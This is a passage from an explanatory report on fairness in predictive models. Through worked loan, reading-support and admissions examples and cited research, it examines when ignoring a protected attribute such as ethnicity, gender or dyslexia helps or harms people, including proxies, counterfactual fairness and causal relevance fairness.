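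The guarantee covers only group averages. Women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower prediction from the aware model, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may find this unfair. The guarantee also fails when a cut-off is applied. If the course admits everyone with a predicted chance above 0.5, both models admit exactly the people who passed the initial test, and men are again ahead by 5 points. Cut-offs can also greatly widen a small gap. In another of their examples, maths graduates pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. Four-fifths of the men studied maths and four-fifths of the women studied statistics, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 points. A model that can output only yes or no accepts every maths graduate and no statistics graduate, which produces a gap of 60 points.

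Adding the attribute doesn't help if the outcomes themselves are unfair, because the aware model reproduces them in full. In the salary example, it would recommend 500 less for every immigrant. A blind model can narrow such a gap and still do harm. Ashurst and colleagues imagine reviewers who give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. With the same four-fifths split, a blind model scores maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now scores statistics below maths, although the reviewers valued the two degrees equally.

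How often this happens in practice is unclear. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal models in which a blind predictor could introduce a disparity even with well-behaved training. That disparity exceeded 0.01 in 16% of the models. However, random models may not resemble real data.

### Training with the attribute but predicting without it

One of the three banks at the start of the report used ethnicity in training to keep approval rates similar, but left it out of the finished formula. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes" and argue that they can work only through proxies.

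If the features completely reveal a person's gender, the formula can reconstruct it and make any prediction that a model given gender can make. Usually the features reveal gender only partly, and the prediction then depends on how typical a person's features are of their gender.

Lipton and colleagues invented a dataset of 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then applied a published training method designed to equalise the two hiring rates, with experience and hair length as the only inputs.

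The method nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. To hire more women, the formula has to reward a trait that is more common among women, such as inexperience or long hair. Rewarding long hair reduces accuracy much less, because rewarding inexperience would contradict the hiring record. Women did better on average, but the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, who were among the best qualified and whom the employer would have hired before. It also accepted some long-haired men who would otherwise have had too little experience to be hired.

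The same thing happened with real applicants. Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (0.59 on the 0.5-to-1 scale described earlier). Even so, the equalising method changed the prediction for 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose records looked more like men's.

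Lipton and colleagues recommend predicting as accurately as possible and then setting a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that no blind formula can be more accurate at the same approval rates, because separate cut-offs select the most promising people in each group. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs brought the women's admission rate to 78.3% of the men's, compared with 77.6% for the blind method at the same accuracy. Reducing accuracy by less than one further percentage point made the rates practically equal. The proof assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them.

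This solution uses gender openly, which the blind method was meant to avoid. But the blind method also depends on gender, which it estimates. Lipton and colleagues conjectured that such methods always rely on estimates of the attribute, and later work proved this for classification, according to *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024).

### Removing the proxies as well

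Deleting the proxies along with the attribute helps somewhat. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with gender from the census data one at a time, the false labels had less and less effect on the gap between men and women.

The harm from removing those features depends on what other information they contain. In the earlier loan example, income was correlated with ethnicity but also accounted for all the differences in repayment. A bank that deleted income would have to predict 76.5% for all 2,000 applicants, so it could no longer tell safe borrowers from risky ones in either group.

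Lindholm and colleagues give an insurance example in which expected claims depend on a feature X₁ but not on another feature, X₂. Among one insurer's customers, the protected attribute happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. If the insurer deleted every correlated feature, it would have none left and would charge everyone the same. A competitor whose customers showed no correlation between the protected attribute and X₁ could keep using X₁, although it measures the same risk for both insurers.

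They also state that a single average price is the only one independent of the attribute, but a price based on 9X₁ − X₂ is independent of it too, because the two correlations cancel out. That price preserves about 99% of the variation in expected claims. However, it gives customers a discount for a high X₂, even though X₂ has nothing to do with what they are expected to claim. As in the hair-length problem, cancelling out a proxy can lose little accuracy and still treat individuals arbitrarily.

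Some features can be deleted without making predictions less accurate. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a legal test that compares models. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses the postcode, the lender should choose the other. When accuracy differs, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap how much proxy power a model may have. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, advise against deleting any features before training, since a model trained on all of them is less likely to miss patterns specific to a minority. The two proposals are compatible if developers train the full model first and then measure how much accuracy is lost with each deletion.

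A bank that never asks about ethnicity can't reliably find the proxies for it. The bank could guess each applicant's group from the other features and equalise results between the guessed groups, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this does not guarantee equal results between the real groups. In the two-part city, a bank could give the north and south the same distribution of scores and still favour, within each part, the streets where more of group 1 live.

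### When does a correlated feature count as a proxy?

Almost every feature has some correlation with ethnicity or sex, so a ban on proxies needs a definition narrower than correlation. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in use and finds that they combine several conditions. The most basic is capacity, meaning the feature can predict the protected attribute. Another is use, meaning the feature affects the model's prediction.

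A model's ability to infer an omitted attribute is harmless if the model doesn't use it, and the résumé studies disagree about how much models do. Tan and colleagues found that language models favoured résumés with cues typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability score, although their models could often infer the applicants' backgrounds. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the bias appeared severe, but it disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

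Capacity and use together are still not enough to make a feature a proxy. Tschantz gives the counterexample of using a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The test result is correlated with race and the model uses it, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when it bears directly on the disease. Correlation also varies by place. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with race in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It is unclear which of these correlations should count for a hiring model sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta.

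A better criterion is *why* the feature is useful. Tschantz attributes one version to the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose example is membership of a Facebook group related to genetic cancer risk. Membership predicts insurance claims, but it would probably stop doing so if the insurer knew the applicants' genetic risk, because it is useful only as a sign of that risk.

This suggests testing for omitted-variable bias by training the model with and without the protected attribute and checking whether the feature's weight changes. In Žliobaitė's example, the weight on education falls from 128 to 100 when ethnicity is added, so 28 of the 128 came from education standing in for ethnicity. In the two-part city, the postcode's weight falls to zero. The weight on the sickle-cell test should hardly change when race is added, and neither should the weight on income in the earlier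 loan example.

The test fits the ordinary idea of a stand-in better than correlation does, and it allows for degrees. It is less reliable when features overlap. If two features carry identical information, some training methods split the weight equally between them and others give it all to one, more or less at random, so the test can't show which is the proxy for which. Large language models have no single weight per feature to compare, but researchers can alter their internal representations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes adding a historically Black or mainly white college to anonymous résumés. The resulting bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of race, which suggests that the college was partly a proxy for race.

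Even a perfect test would not settle whether using the proxy is wrong. In *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), software detects the proxy and a person judges whether its use is appropriate. Tschantz describes a disagreement about that judgement. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole think one reason to ban even accurate uses of race is that open use reinforces contempt for a group. They hesitate to condemn a proxy while it stays hidden, because it doesn't have this effect. Prince and Schwarcz object that the people affected end up with the same results the ban was meant to prevent. Their objection is stronger for a refused borrower in the south of the city, who is no better off when the bank uses a postcode instead of the protected attribute. It is weaker for the immigrants in the salary example, because the blind model reproduces only part of the original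 penalty.

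## How ignoring a learning disability can leave a student worse off

When a model isn't given a person's group, proxies in the other features can supply some of the missing information. Without proxies, the model gives the same prediction to people who differ in the outcome it is predicting. For example, a school might know which pupils have dyslexia, a learning disability that makes reading and spelling slow and unreliable, but leave the diagnosis out of its predictions.

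### A disability that affects the outcome

The school wants to predict which of 1,000 pupils will need reading support next year. They all have the same marks, and marks are the model's only feature. Of the 100 pupils with dyslexia, 60% will need support. Of the other 900, 10% will. The blind model gives every pupil the same estimate:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

The school offers support to anyone whose estimate is above 30%.

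| | Pupils with dyslexia | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 |
| Will need support | 60 | 90 |
| Blind model's estimate | 15% | 15% |
| Aware model's estimate | 60% | 10% |
| Offers under the blind model | 0 | 0 |
| Offers under the aware model | 100 | 0 |

The blind model helps no pupils, while the aware model offers support to the 100 pupils with dyslexia, 60 of whom need it. Neither model identifies the other 90 pupils who will need support, because nothing in their records distinguishes them from their classmates.

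The 15% estimate is correct for the 1,000 pupils as a group, but 45 percentage points too low for those with dyslexia and 5 percentage points too high for everyone else.

The blind model also does badly by the school's own standard. A cut-off of 30% makes sense if reaching one pupil who needs support is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3, places. By that measure, the aware model uses 100 places to produce a benefit worth 200 places, while the blind model produces no benefit.

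A proxy for dyslexia would help somewhat. Suppose teachers also record which pupils spell badly, and these include 80 of those with dyslexia and 90 of the others. Suppose too that, within each group, good and bad spellers need reading support equally often. The blind model now estimates that 57 of the 170 bad spellers, or 34%, need support, so the school offers 170 places and reaches 57 pupils who need one. With the aware model, the school reaches 60 such pupils with 100 places. The blind model also misses the 20 pupils with dyslexia who spell well, 12 of whom need support.

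Giving every pupil a detailed reading test might make it unnecessary to know who has a diagnosed learning disability, just as a perfect measure of driving ability would make it unnecessary to know who has a visual impairment. How much harm ignoring the diagnosis does therefore depends on what else the school knows.

### A disability that changes what the evidence means

A disability can also distort a feature without affecting the outcome. Suppose a college admits applicants who score at least 65 on a timed test. One applicant with dyslexia has an ability of 70 on the same scale, but reading the questions slowly costs 10 points, so the applicant scores 60:

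score = ability − 10 × A,

where A is 1 for applicants with dyslexia and 0 for others. As a causal diagram, this is

dyslexia → score ← ability → success on the course.

The music course described earlier had the same structure, with gender affecting the initial test but not the final one.

A college using an aware model adds back the 10 points lost to dyslexia and admits the applicant. A college that treats scores as ability rejects the applicant and admits someone without dyslexia whose ability is 66. A blind model trained on past applicants does only slightly better. If one in ten people who score 60 has dyslexia, the average ability of everyone with that score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61. The model estimates 61 for all ten, which is 1 point too high for nine of them and 9 points too low for the one with dyslexia.

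The college could change the test conditions instead of the model. If it gave applicants with dyslexia enough extra time, as disability law often requires, a score of 70 would mean the same for everyone, and a model that ignored dyslexia would treat them correctly. But the staff running the test would still have to know who has dyslexia.

Trewin's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) describes a similar problem in hiring. A job attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have disabilities. They all take an online test, and software uses their results, résumés and letters to choose 20 to interview. Five applicants take longer to answer because the test does not work properly with their screen readers or magnifiers. If the software treats slow answers as a sign of weak knowledge, it may exclude all five even though it has no information about their disabilities.

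Giving the software each applicant's disability status might not solve this. Suppose the faulty test lowers those five applicants' scores by 10 points each and doesn't affect the other 45 disabled applicants. A model with a single yes-or-no input for disability would add the average loss, 1 point, to all 50 scores. The five would still be 9 points short, and the other 45 would each gain an unwarranted point. A more specific input, such as whether someone uses a screen reader, would give the model only five examples to learn from. Trewin considers the diversity of disabilities the greatest difference between disability and other protected attributes, and warns that machine learning often treats unusual cases as noise.

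In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) cite some evidence that spelling-correction tools handle dyslexic spelling poorly. They suggest, as hypotheses for researchers to test, that automatic essay graders and hiring systems that analyse applicants' writing could misjudge people with cognitive disabilities.

### When both groups and the lender lose

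Blindness can hurt everyone involved if a feature means opposite things in two groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* gives having children as an example of such a feature, because it correlates with more time at work among men and less among women. The paper then constructs a lending case in which the two groups are equally large and half of each group has the feature. These are the repayment rates:

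| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,200 loan applicants, 300 in each cell. It earns 2 units on every repaid loan and loses 3 on every default, so it breaks even on borrowers who repay 60% of the time. With an aware model, the bank lends to the 600 people in the two better cells. Of these, 400 repay and 200 default, for a profit of 200 units.

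A blind model uses only whether applicants have the feature, and half of applicants repay whether they have it or not. Since 50% is below the break-even rate, the bank lends to nobody. Both groups lose all their loans, including 400 that borrowers would have repaid, and the bank loses its profit. As in the earlier case where both groups repaid 81% of the time, the protected attribute is uncorrelated with repayment and matters only because it shows how to interpret the feature.

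The result changes with the price of the loan. Suppose the bank earns 3 units on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it breaks even when 40% of borrowers repay. The blind model now approves all 1,200 applicants and earns 600 units, while the aware model approves the same 600 as before and earns 800. The bank still earns 200 units less with the blind model, but 600 more people get loans, of whom 200 repay and 400 default.

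### Using the same information for another decision

Taking dyslexia into account helps the dyslexic pupils in the first example because a higher estimate gets them support. It can hurt them when a lower estimate makes them lose something. Suppose the same 1,000 pupils apply for a course, and those with dyslexia have a 40% chance of passing, compared with 90% for the others. The blind model gives everyone 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%. If admission requires at least 70%, the blind model admits all 1,000, while the aware model rejects the 100 applicants with dyslexia, 40 of whom would have passed.

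Taking dyslexia into account can also leave pupils without it worse off. Suppose the school offers reading support to pupils whose estimated chance of needing it is above 12%, instead of 30%. The blind model estimates 15% for every pupil, so they all qualify. The aware model estimates 10% for the 900 pupils without dyslexia, so they lose their support, although 90 of them need it.

| Decision | Blind model selects | Aware model selects | Error rate in the affected group, blind → aware |
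|---|---|---|---|
| Support above 30% | Nobody | 100 pupils with dyslexia | 60% → 40% |
| Admission from 70% | All 1,000 | 900 pupils without dyslexia | 60% → 40% |
| Support above 12% | All 1,000 | 100 pupils with dyslexia | 90% → 10% |

The affected group is the one whose treatment changes, which is pupils with dyslexia in the first two rows and the other pupils in the last. An error is selecting a pupil who will not need support or will not pass, or leaving out one who will. The aware model makes fewer errors in every row, but the affected group gains support in the first row and loses something in the other two.

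The cut-off determines whose treatment changes. The blind estimate always lies between the two groups' actual rates. In the support example, using the diagnosis changes the outcome for pupils with dyslexia if the cut-off is between 15% and 60%, and for other pupils if it is between 10% and 15%. Outside those ranges, both models lead to the same offers.

The outcome also depends on how many pupils have dyslexia. If more than 400 of the 1,000 did, the blind estimate would exceed 30% and everyone would get support. When the group is small, its members' needs have little effect on the average.

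In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) make a related distinction in medicine. They call a decision "polar" if people generally want one result more than the other, as when a hospital allocates scarce care among patients who could all benefit. In a polar decision, someone may prefer an error in their favor, as the college applicants with dyslexia probably would. In other decisions, doctors weigh benefits and harms to find the best option for each patient, so the patient usually wants an accurate prediction.

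Beigang thinks it is often permissible to ignore a protected attribute that affects the outcome, and mentions affirmative action. This view fits the course, where ignoring dyslexia lets in people who would otherwise be turned away, but not reading support with a cut-off of 30%, where ignoring dyslexia leaves 60 pupils without help.

Even in the college case, applicants with dyslexia may not benefit from the college ignoring their dyslexia. Of the 100 who get in, 60 will fail, and a failed year can cost them money and damage their confidence. Trewin follows the United Nations convention on disability in treating disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and the available infrastructure. On this view, the 40% pass rate depends on the course as well as the students, and a college that knew about the dyslexia could try to raise that rate instead of turning these applicants away.

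### What "worse off" means

The claim that ignoring a learning disability leaves a student worse off here means worse off than under a model that uses the disability and has the same other features, training data and cut-off. It also matters whether the claim is about a group on average or one student, and whether it concerns accuracy or what students receive.

For a group's accuracy, let err_a(h) be the share of group a that model h gets wrong. The blind model h₀ leaves the group worse off than the aware model h₁ if

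err_a(h₀) > err_a(h₁).

For what the group receives, *Protecting the Protected Group* defines a group's welfare as

W_a(c) = E[v · c | A = a],

where c is 1 if a person receives the benefit and 0 otherwise, and v is its value to that person. A fairness rule harms a group if the group's welfare falls once the decision-maker has adopted the best policy the rule allows. If support is worth 1 to pupils who need it and nothing to the rest, a cut-off of 30% gives the pupils with dyslexia an average welfare of 0 under the blind model and 0.6 under the aware model.

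At the college, the two measures disagree. The blind model is less accurate for applicants with dyslexia but gives them 100 more places.

Individuals can also fare differently from their group. Suppose 20 of the 100 pupils with dyslexia have a mild form and only a 15% chance of needing support, while the other 80 have a chance of about 71%. The blind estimate is exactly right for the 20, and the aware estimate of 60% is 45 points too high. With the aware model, they still get support, so the error harms them only if the sessions make them miss lessons they would rather attend.

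A school may have a fixed number of places instead of a fixed cut-off. If it had 100 places and used the blind model, it would have to draw lots among 1,000 pupils with identical estimates, and would on average reach 15 who need support. With the aware model, it would reach 60. Pupils without dyslexia would do slightly worse under the aware model, because the lottery would have given places to about nine of them who need help.

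### A condition for using group membership

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose a test for when a model may use a sensitive attribute. They start from two principles of medical ethics, to do the best one can for patients and to do them no harm. In their set-up, each group has its own model h_a, and a pooled model h₀ ignores group membership. They require

err_a(h_a) ≤ err_a(h₀) for every group a, and

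err_a(h_a) ≤ err_a(h_b) for every pair of groups a and b.

The first condition, which Ustun and colleagues call rationality, is that no group should do better under a model that ignores its attribute. The second, envy-freeness, is that no group should do better under another group's model. Both conditions apply to new people as well as those in the training data.

In one example, the same features point to opposite outcomes in two groups. Separate models make errors for 33% of each group. A pooled model has to treat both groups alike, so it fits the larger one. Group A is only slightly larger, with 604 people to group B's 600, but the pooled model makes errors for 33% of A and 67% of B. Requiring the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups would bring both error rates to 50%, which helps B but still leaves it worse off than with its own model.

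The aware model meets both conditions in the reading-support example. But it also meets them when the college rejects every applicant with dyslexia and when the school withdraws support from 900 pupils, because the conditions measure only accuracy. Ustun and colleagues intend them for settings such as medicine, where people benefit from accurate predictions. For hiring and sentencing, they consider equal treatment or equal results between groups more suitable.

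The conditions also apply to groups rather than to each member. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and says explicitly that not every individual has to prefer the assigned model. Its algorithm is meant to meet the conditions without sensitive attributes by finding useful groups in the features. This could work with the spelling records but not with marks alone, because every pupil in the example has the same marks.

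Using an attribute does not guarantee that a model meets the conditions. A separate model for a small group has little data to learn from and may do worse than the pooled model. In Ustun and colleagues' proof, the number of people needed to confirm an accuracy gain grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes about four times as many people to confirm. They tested several methods on five real datasets. Training a separate logistic regression for every combination of attributes led to detectable violations on three datasets, while a more cautious procedure that split groups only where the data supported it led to none.

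Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that using protected attributes can make a model less accurate for some groups, even with a reasonable amount of data. They trained models to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, using records of 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, and the rate for women under 30 from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it raised the rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

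One cause is a formula too simple to fit the data. Suriyakumar and colleagues imagine an illness that all the young men and older women in a dataset have, but none of the young women or older men. A model that can only add one amount for being young and another for being female gives young women both amounts, so it wrongly predicts that all 24 of them are ill. A model without sex or age predicts that nobody is ill, which is right for the young women but wrong for the 50 people who have the disease. The model that uses sex and age makes 24 errors instead of 50, but all of them affect young women.

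A patient from that group would have good reason to withhold her age or sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people will report their attributes truthfully only if a model meets both conditions. They note that this assumes people want accurate predictions. At the college, applicants with dyslexia would want to hide it even from a model that met both conditions.

### Does a diagnosis lower expectations?

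Another objection to the aware model is that a diagnosis can do harm. Teachers who know that a pupil has a learning disability may expect less, and the pupil may then achieve less. If so, perhaps the school should ignore the diagnosis even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate.

*Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems on Teachers' Stereotypes* (Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche, 2025) tested part of this claim with 413 German teachers. All read the same description of an imaginary ten-year-old who had struggled with reading, writing and mathematics since starting school. Some teachers, chosen at random, also read that the child had a "learning disability", others read that the child had "special learning needs", and the rest saw no label.

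Of the teachers who saw and remembered the "learning disability" label, 49% recommended a special school for the child's secondary education, compared with 27% of those who saw no label. Teachers who remembered the label also expected the child to leave school with a lower qualification and thought the child was less likely to get a university degree. The label did not significantly change their expectations for the next class test, their choice of maths exercises or how competent they considered the child.

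The wording of a diagnosis seems to matter. In Germany, "special learning needs" has officially replaced "learning disability" as the label. The newer label did not significantly lower expectations, and teachers who remembered it were keener to improve the child's performance than those who remembered the older one.

The experiment is limited evidence about dyslexia. Both German labels refer to serious, lasting problems in several subjects. The teachers were judging a short description, not a pupil they taught. A third of those shown a label did not remember it, and the main comparisons separate them from the teachers who did. Teachers who remember labels may differ from those who don't, so these comparisons are less reliable than comparisons between the original random groups.

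But *The Influence of Diagnostic Labels on the Evaluation of Students* (Franz, Richter and colleagues, 2023), which combined 60 experiments with 8,295 participants, found that labels made evaluations worse overall. Kashikar and colleagues report that the effect was largest for academic judgements.

Pupils react to being labelled dyslexic in different ways. *The assignment and distribution of the dyslexia label* (2021) cites a study in which young people whose parents or teachers called them dyslexic had lower academic aspirations than matched peers. It also cites interviews in which a label reduced stigma and explained why a child was struggling. *Challenging school-related situations faced by students with dyslexia* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that a diagnosis brought some students relief and made others feel different. It suggests that labels help more when adults also talk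 about strengths, and lead to stigma when adults describe only deficits.

This evidence is a stronger reason to be careful about who sees a diagnosis than to keep the diagnosis out of a model. The school in the example already knows which pupils have dyslexia, so its choice of model doesn't affect any harm from making the diagnosis. The school can let the model use the diagnosis but give teachers only a list of pupils to invite for support. Teachers may guess why a pupil is on the list, but using the blind model to prevent that guess would leave 60 pupils without help.

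The aware model also depends on who has a diagnosis. *The assignment and distribution of the dyslexia label* notes the concern that struggling readers without a label may miss out on support. Suppose 40 of the 100 pupils with dyslexia were never diagnosed. The model groups them with the other 900 and gives all 940 an estimate of about 12%. At a cut-off of 30%, the school reaches 36 of the 60 pupils with dyslexia who need support and misses the other 24.

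The objection is much stronger if the model learns to predict teachers' judgements. Suppose a school system trained a model on recommendations like those in the German experiment. The model would learn that a "learning disability" label makes a special school 22 percentage points more likely to be the right choice, although the children were otherwise identical. In Beigang's example of the resulting error, a model predicts that a student with a learning disability will do terribly when the disability has only a slight effect. The student would be better off with a blind model, or with an aware model trained on reading tests that every child took under suitable conditions.

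## Why the usual fairness criteria cannot settle both cases

The bank that ignores ethnicity and the school that ignores dyslexia follow the same rule, but most people would judge them differently. Each of these claims is plausible on its own:

1. A prediction is fair whenever it ignores the protected attribute.
2. The blind prediction of who will repay a loan is fair.
3. The blind prediction of who will need reading support is unfair.

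These claims cannot all be true, because the rule that ignoring the attribute is always enough for fairness contradicts the claim that the school's prediction is unfair. The loan case is the main reason to believe the rule, so anyone who gives up the rule needs another explanation of why the bank acts fairly.

Someone could keep the rule by insisting that the school does nothing wrong. Most researchers instead give up the rule, so they need a criterion that the blind loan model meets and the blind support model fails.

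### Graduate School and Jobs

One reason to ignore protected attributes is formal equality of opportunity, the principle that anyone may apply for a desirable position, selectors judge applicants on their merits, and the best-qualified applicant gets the position. Ethnicity is rarely a merit, so ignoring it seems like a way to follow the principle, but two invented cases from the philosophical literature show that ignoring ethnicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so.

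In "Graduate School", a programme receives too many applications to read by hand, so it screens them with a model that never receives race as an input. Nobody knows that the training data are heavily biased against a small minority, or that the other features reveal who belongs to it. The model rejects some applicants because they belong to this minority, so they do no better than if they had never applied. Unawareness is therefore not sufficient for formal equality of opportunity.

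In "Jobs", an employer gives applicants a free aptitude test. Members of a minority are as well qualified as everyone else but get lower scores, because a stereotype about their group puts them under extra pressure during the test. The employer knows this and adjusts their scores upwards. The adjustment uses the protected attribute, but if it is the right size, the employer judges everyone on merit. So unawareness is not necessary for fairness either. The case assumes that the stereotype lowers scores, whether or not real tests work this way.

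Graduate School is a proxy problem, and Jobs resembles the timed college test on which dyslexia lowers an applicant's score by 10 points. Neither quite matches the school's problem. In Jobs, the attribute affects the evidence of a person's qualifications but not the qualifications themselves, whereas dyslexia is itself a reason why pupils need support. Formal equality of opportunity is also an odd standard for reading support, which should go to the pupils who need it most, not the best qualified. If we treated need as the relevant merit, the school would violate that standard by overlooking the pupils with dyslexia. But a college that selects on merit would then have a reason to turn away applicants whose dyslexia gives them a 40% chance of passing.

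### Changing the attribute and keeping the person

Kusner and colleagues give counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a different protected attribute would not have changed a person's prediction, this formula:

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a), for every y and every a′.

Here Ŷ_a is the prediction for a person with their actual attribute, and Ŷ_a′ is the prediction the same person would have received if that attribute had been different. To work out Ŷ_a′, we need a causal model that includes the background factors (U), which nothing else in the model influences.

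Take the college that admits applicants who score at least 65, and the applicant with dyslexia who scores 60. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what we know. A score of 60 and a 10-point loss imply an ability of 70.
2. Change the attribute to "no dyslexia" and keep the ability at 70.
3. Recalculate whatever the attribute influences. The score rises to 70.

If the college treats scores as ability, it rejects this applicant but would have admitted the same person without dyslexia, which violates counterfactual fairness. A model that adds back the 10 points meets the criterion because it estimates the applicant's ability as 70 with or without dyslexia.

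The aware model makes different predictions for two applicants who both score 60 if only one has dyslexia. This doesn't violate counterfactual fairness, which compares an applicant with the same applicant under a different value of the protected attribute, not with someone else who has the same score.

Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using a car insurer as their example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear model,

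X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

where X is the feature (a red car), U is aggression and Y is the accident rate. An insurer that uses only X fits the prediction λX, with

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)).

If the insurer uses only X, changing A (race) by one unit changes the prediction by λα, which is not zero. If the insurer uses both X and A, the fitted prediction is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. This equals γU, so the influence of race cancels out. "Counterfactual Fairness" says that leaving out race "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world".

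For the college, α is −10 and both β and γ are 1, so the aware prediction is the score plus 10 points if the applicant has dyslexia. Suppose the standard deviation of ability is 10 points and one applicant in ten has dyslexia. Then λ is 100/109, or about 0.92, and dyslexia lowers an applicant's predicted ability by about 9.2 points in a blind regression.

Kusner and colleagues also tested the criterion on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. They assumed that race, sex and the student's underlying knowledge influence all of these results. Under that assumption, changing a student's race changed the predictions of both the aware and the blind model, although the blind model came closer to meeting the criterion. Changing sex made little difference because sex had little effect on the earlier grades and test scores.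 The prediction error was 0.873 for the aware model and 0.894 for the blind one, compared with 0.918 and 0.929 for two models designed to be counterfactually fair.

These results depend on the assumed causal model, which data can't fully confirm. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations.

### Counterfactual fairness at the school

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence. The blind support model uses only marks, so it passes if dyslexia doesn't affect them. A pupil with dyslexia would then have had the same 15% estimate without it. The aware model fails because it gives this pupil an estimate of 60% but would have given 10% without dyslexia. Counterfactual fairness therefore rules out the aware model, even though that model reaches 60 pupils who need support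 and the blind model helps nobody.

Dyslexia may well lower marks in subjects that require a lot of reading. A blind model trained on pupils with a range of marks would then fail the criterion, because its estimate of need for a pupil with dyslexia would be lower if the pupil didn't have dyslexia and earned better marks. But this is the wrong reason to object to the model. The complaint against the school is that dyslexia has too little influence on its estimates, and removing the influence it does have would make the estimates for pupils with dyslexia even less accurate.

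For cases where the attribute affects the outcome, Kusner and colleagues suggest predicting only the part of the outcome that the attribute does not cause. This makes sense for a bank whose applicants have lost jobs to prejudiced employers, since the bank may not want to count the results of that prejudice against them. At the school, it would mean predicting who would need support if no pupil had dyslexia. The prediction would be a 10% chance for every pupil, which leaves out the need that the support is meant to meet.

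*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) defends counterfactual fairness as only a filter on the information that goes into a predictor. On this account, developers can still add other constraints and decision steps, and anyone who expects the filter alone to solve problems of allocation has misunderstood it. This is a reasonable reply to people who want one criterion for everything, but at the school, the filter removes the most useful information available. If the school uses the diagnosis at a later step, its offers of support depend on dyslexia and so violate the criterion, even if the estimates do not.

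The result for the bank depends on why incomes differ. If ethnicity has no influence on income, the blind loan model is counterfactually fair. If employers' prejudice has lowered incomes in group 2, the model fails, because some members of that group would have had higher incomes and better predictions as members of group 1. The criterion therefore gives the bank and the school different results only when the bank's model fails, and those results are the reverse of the correct ones.

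### The driving licence

Beigang objects to counterfactual fairness, arguing that a prediction can be fair without meeting this criterion. In his driving example, the transport department uses its predicted accident rates to decide who gets a licence. A person with a severe visual impairment would have a lower predicted rate without the impairment, so the prediction is not counterfactually fair. Yet it seems fair to predict accidents from how well people drive.

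A less dangerous activity raises the same problem. An employer needs an intern who speaks English and Spanish, and sets a Spanish exam. Some Hispanic applicants learned Spanish at home instead of at school. Some of them would have failed if they were not Hispanic, so using the exam violates counterfactual fairness. Still, the exam tests a skill that the job requires, and every applicant had the chance to learn it at school.

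A defender could reply that visual impairment should not count as a protected attribute when the decision is about driving. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, and they consider a similar move for university admissions. Suppose women have a lower admission rate only because they apply to more competitive courses. They suggest that if we regard the choice of course as free, we could say that gender is not a protected attribute here. This lets a defender keep the formula, but whoever draws up the list must decide which effects are fair before applying the criterion.

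Beigang thinks the underlying mistake is to assume that every difference in treatment is wrong. Refusing someone a licence because of poor eyesight is discrimination in the neutral sense of treating people differently because of a trait. Whether it is wrong depends on whether the trait influences the decision more than its relevance justifies.

### Causal relevance fairness

Beigang's own criterion, causal relevance fairness, requires that a protected attribute affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome:

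α_Ŷ ≤ α_Y.

α_Y is a person's chance of the outcome with the attribute minus their chance without it, and α_Ŷ is the corresponding difference for the prediction. Beigang compares the two causal criteria in five structures.

| What the attribute affects | Example | Counterfactual fairness | Causal relevance fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prediction | A model predicts reoffending from ethnicity | Fails | Fails |
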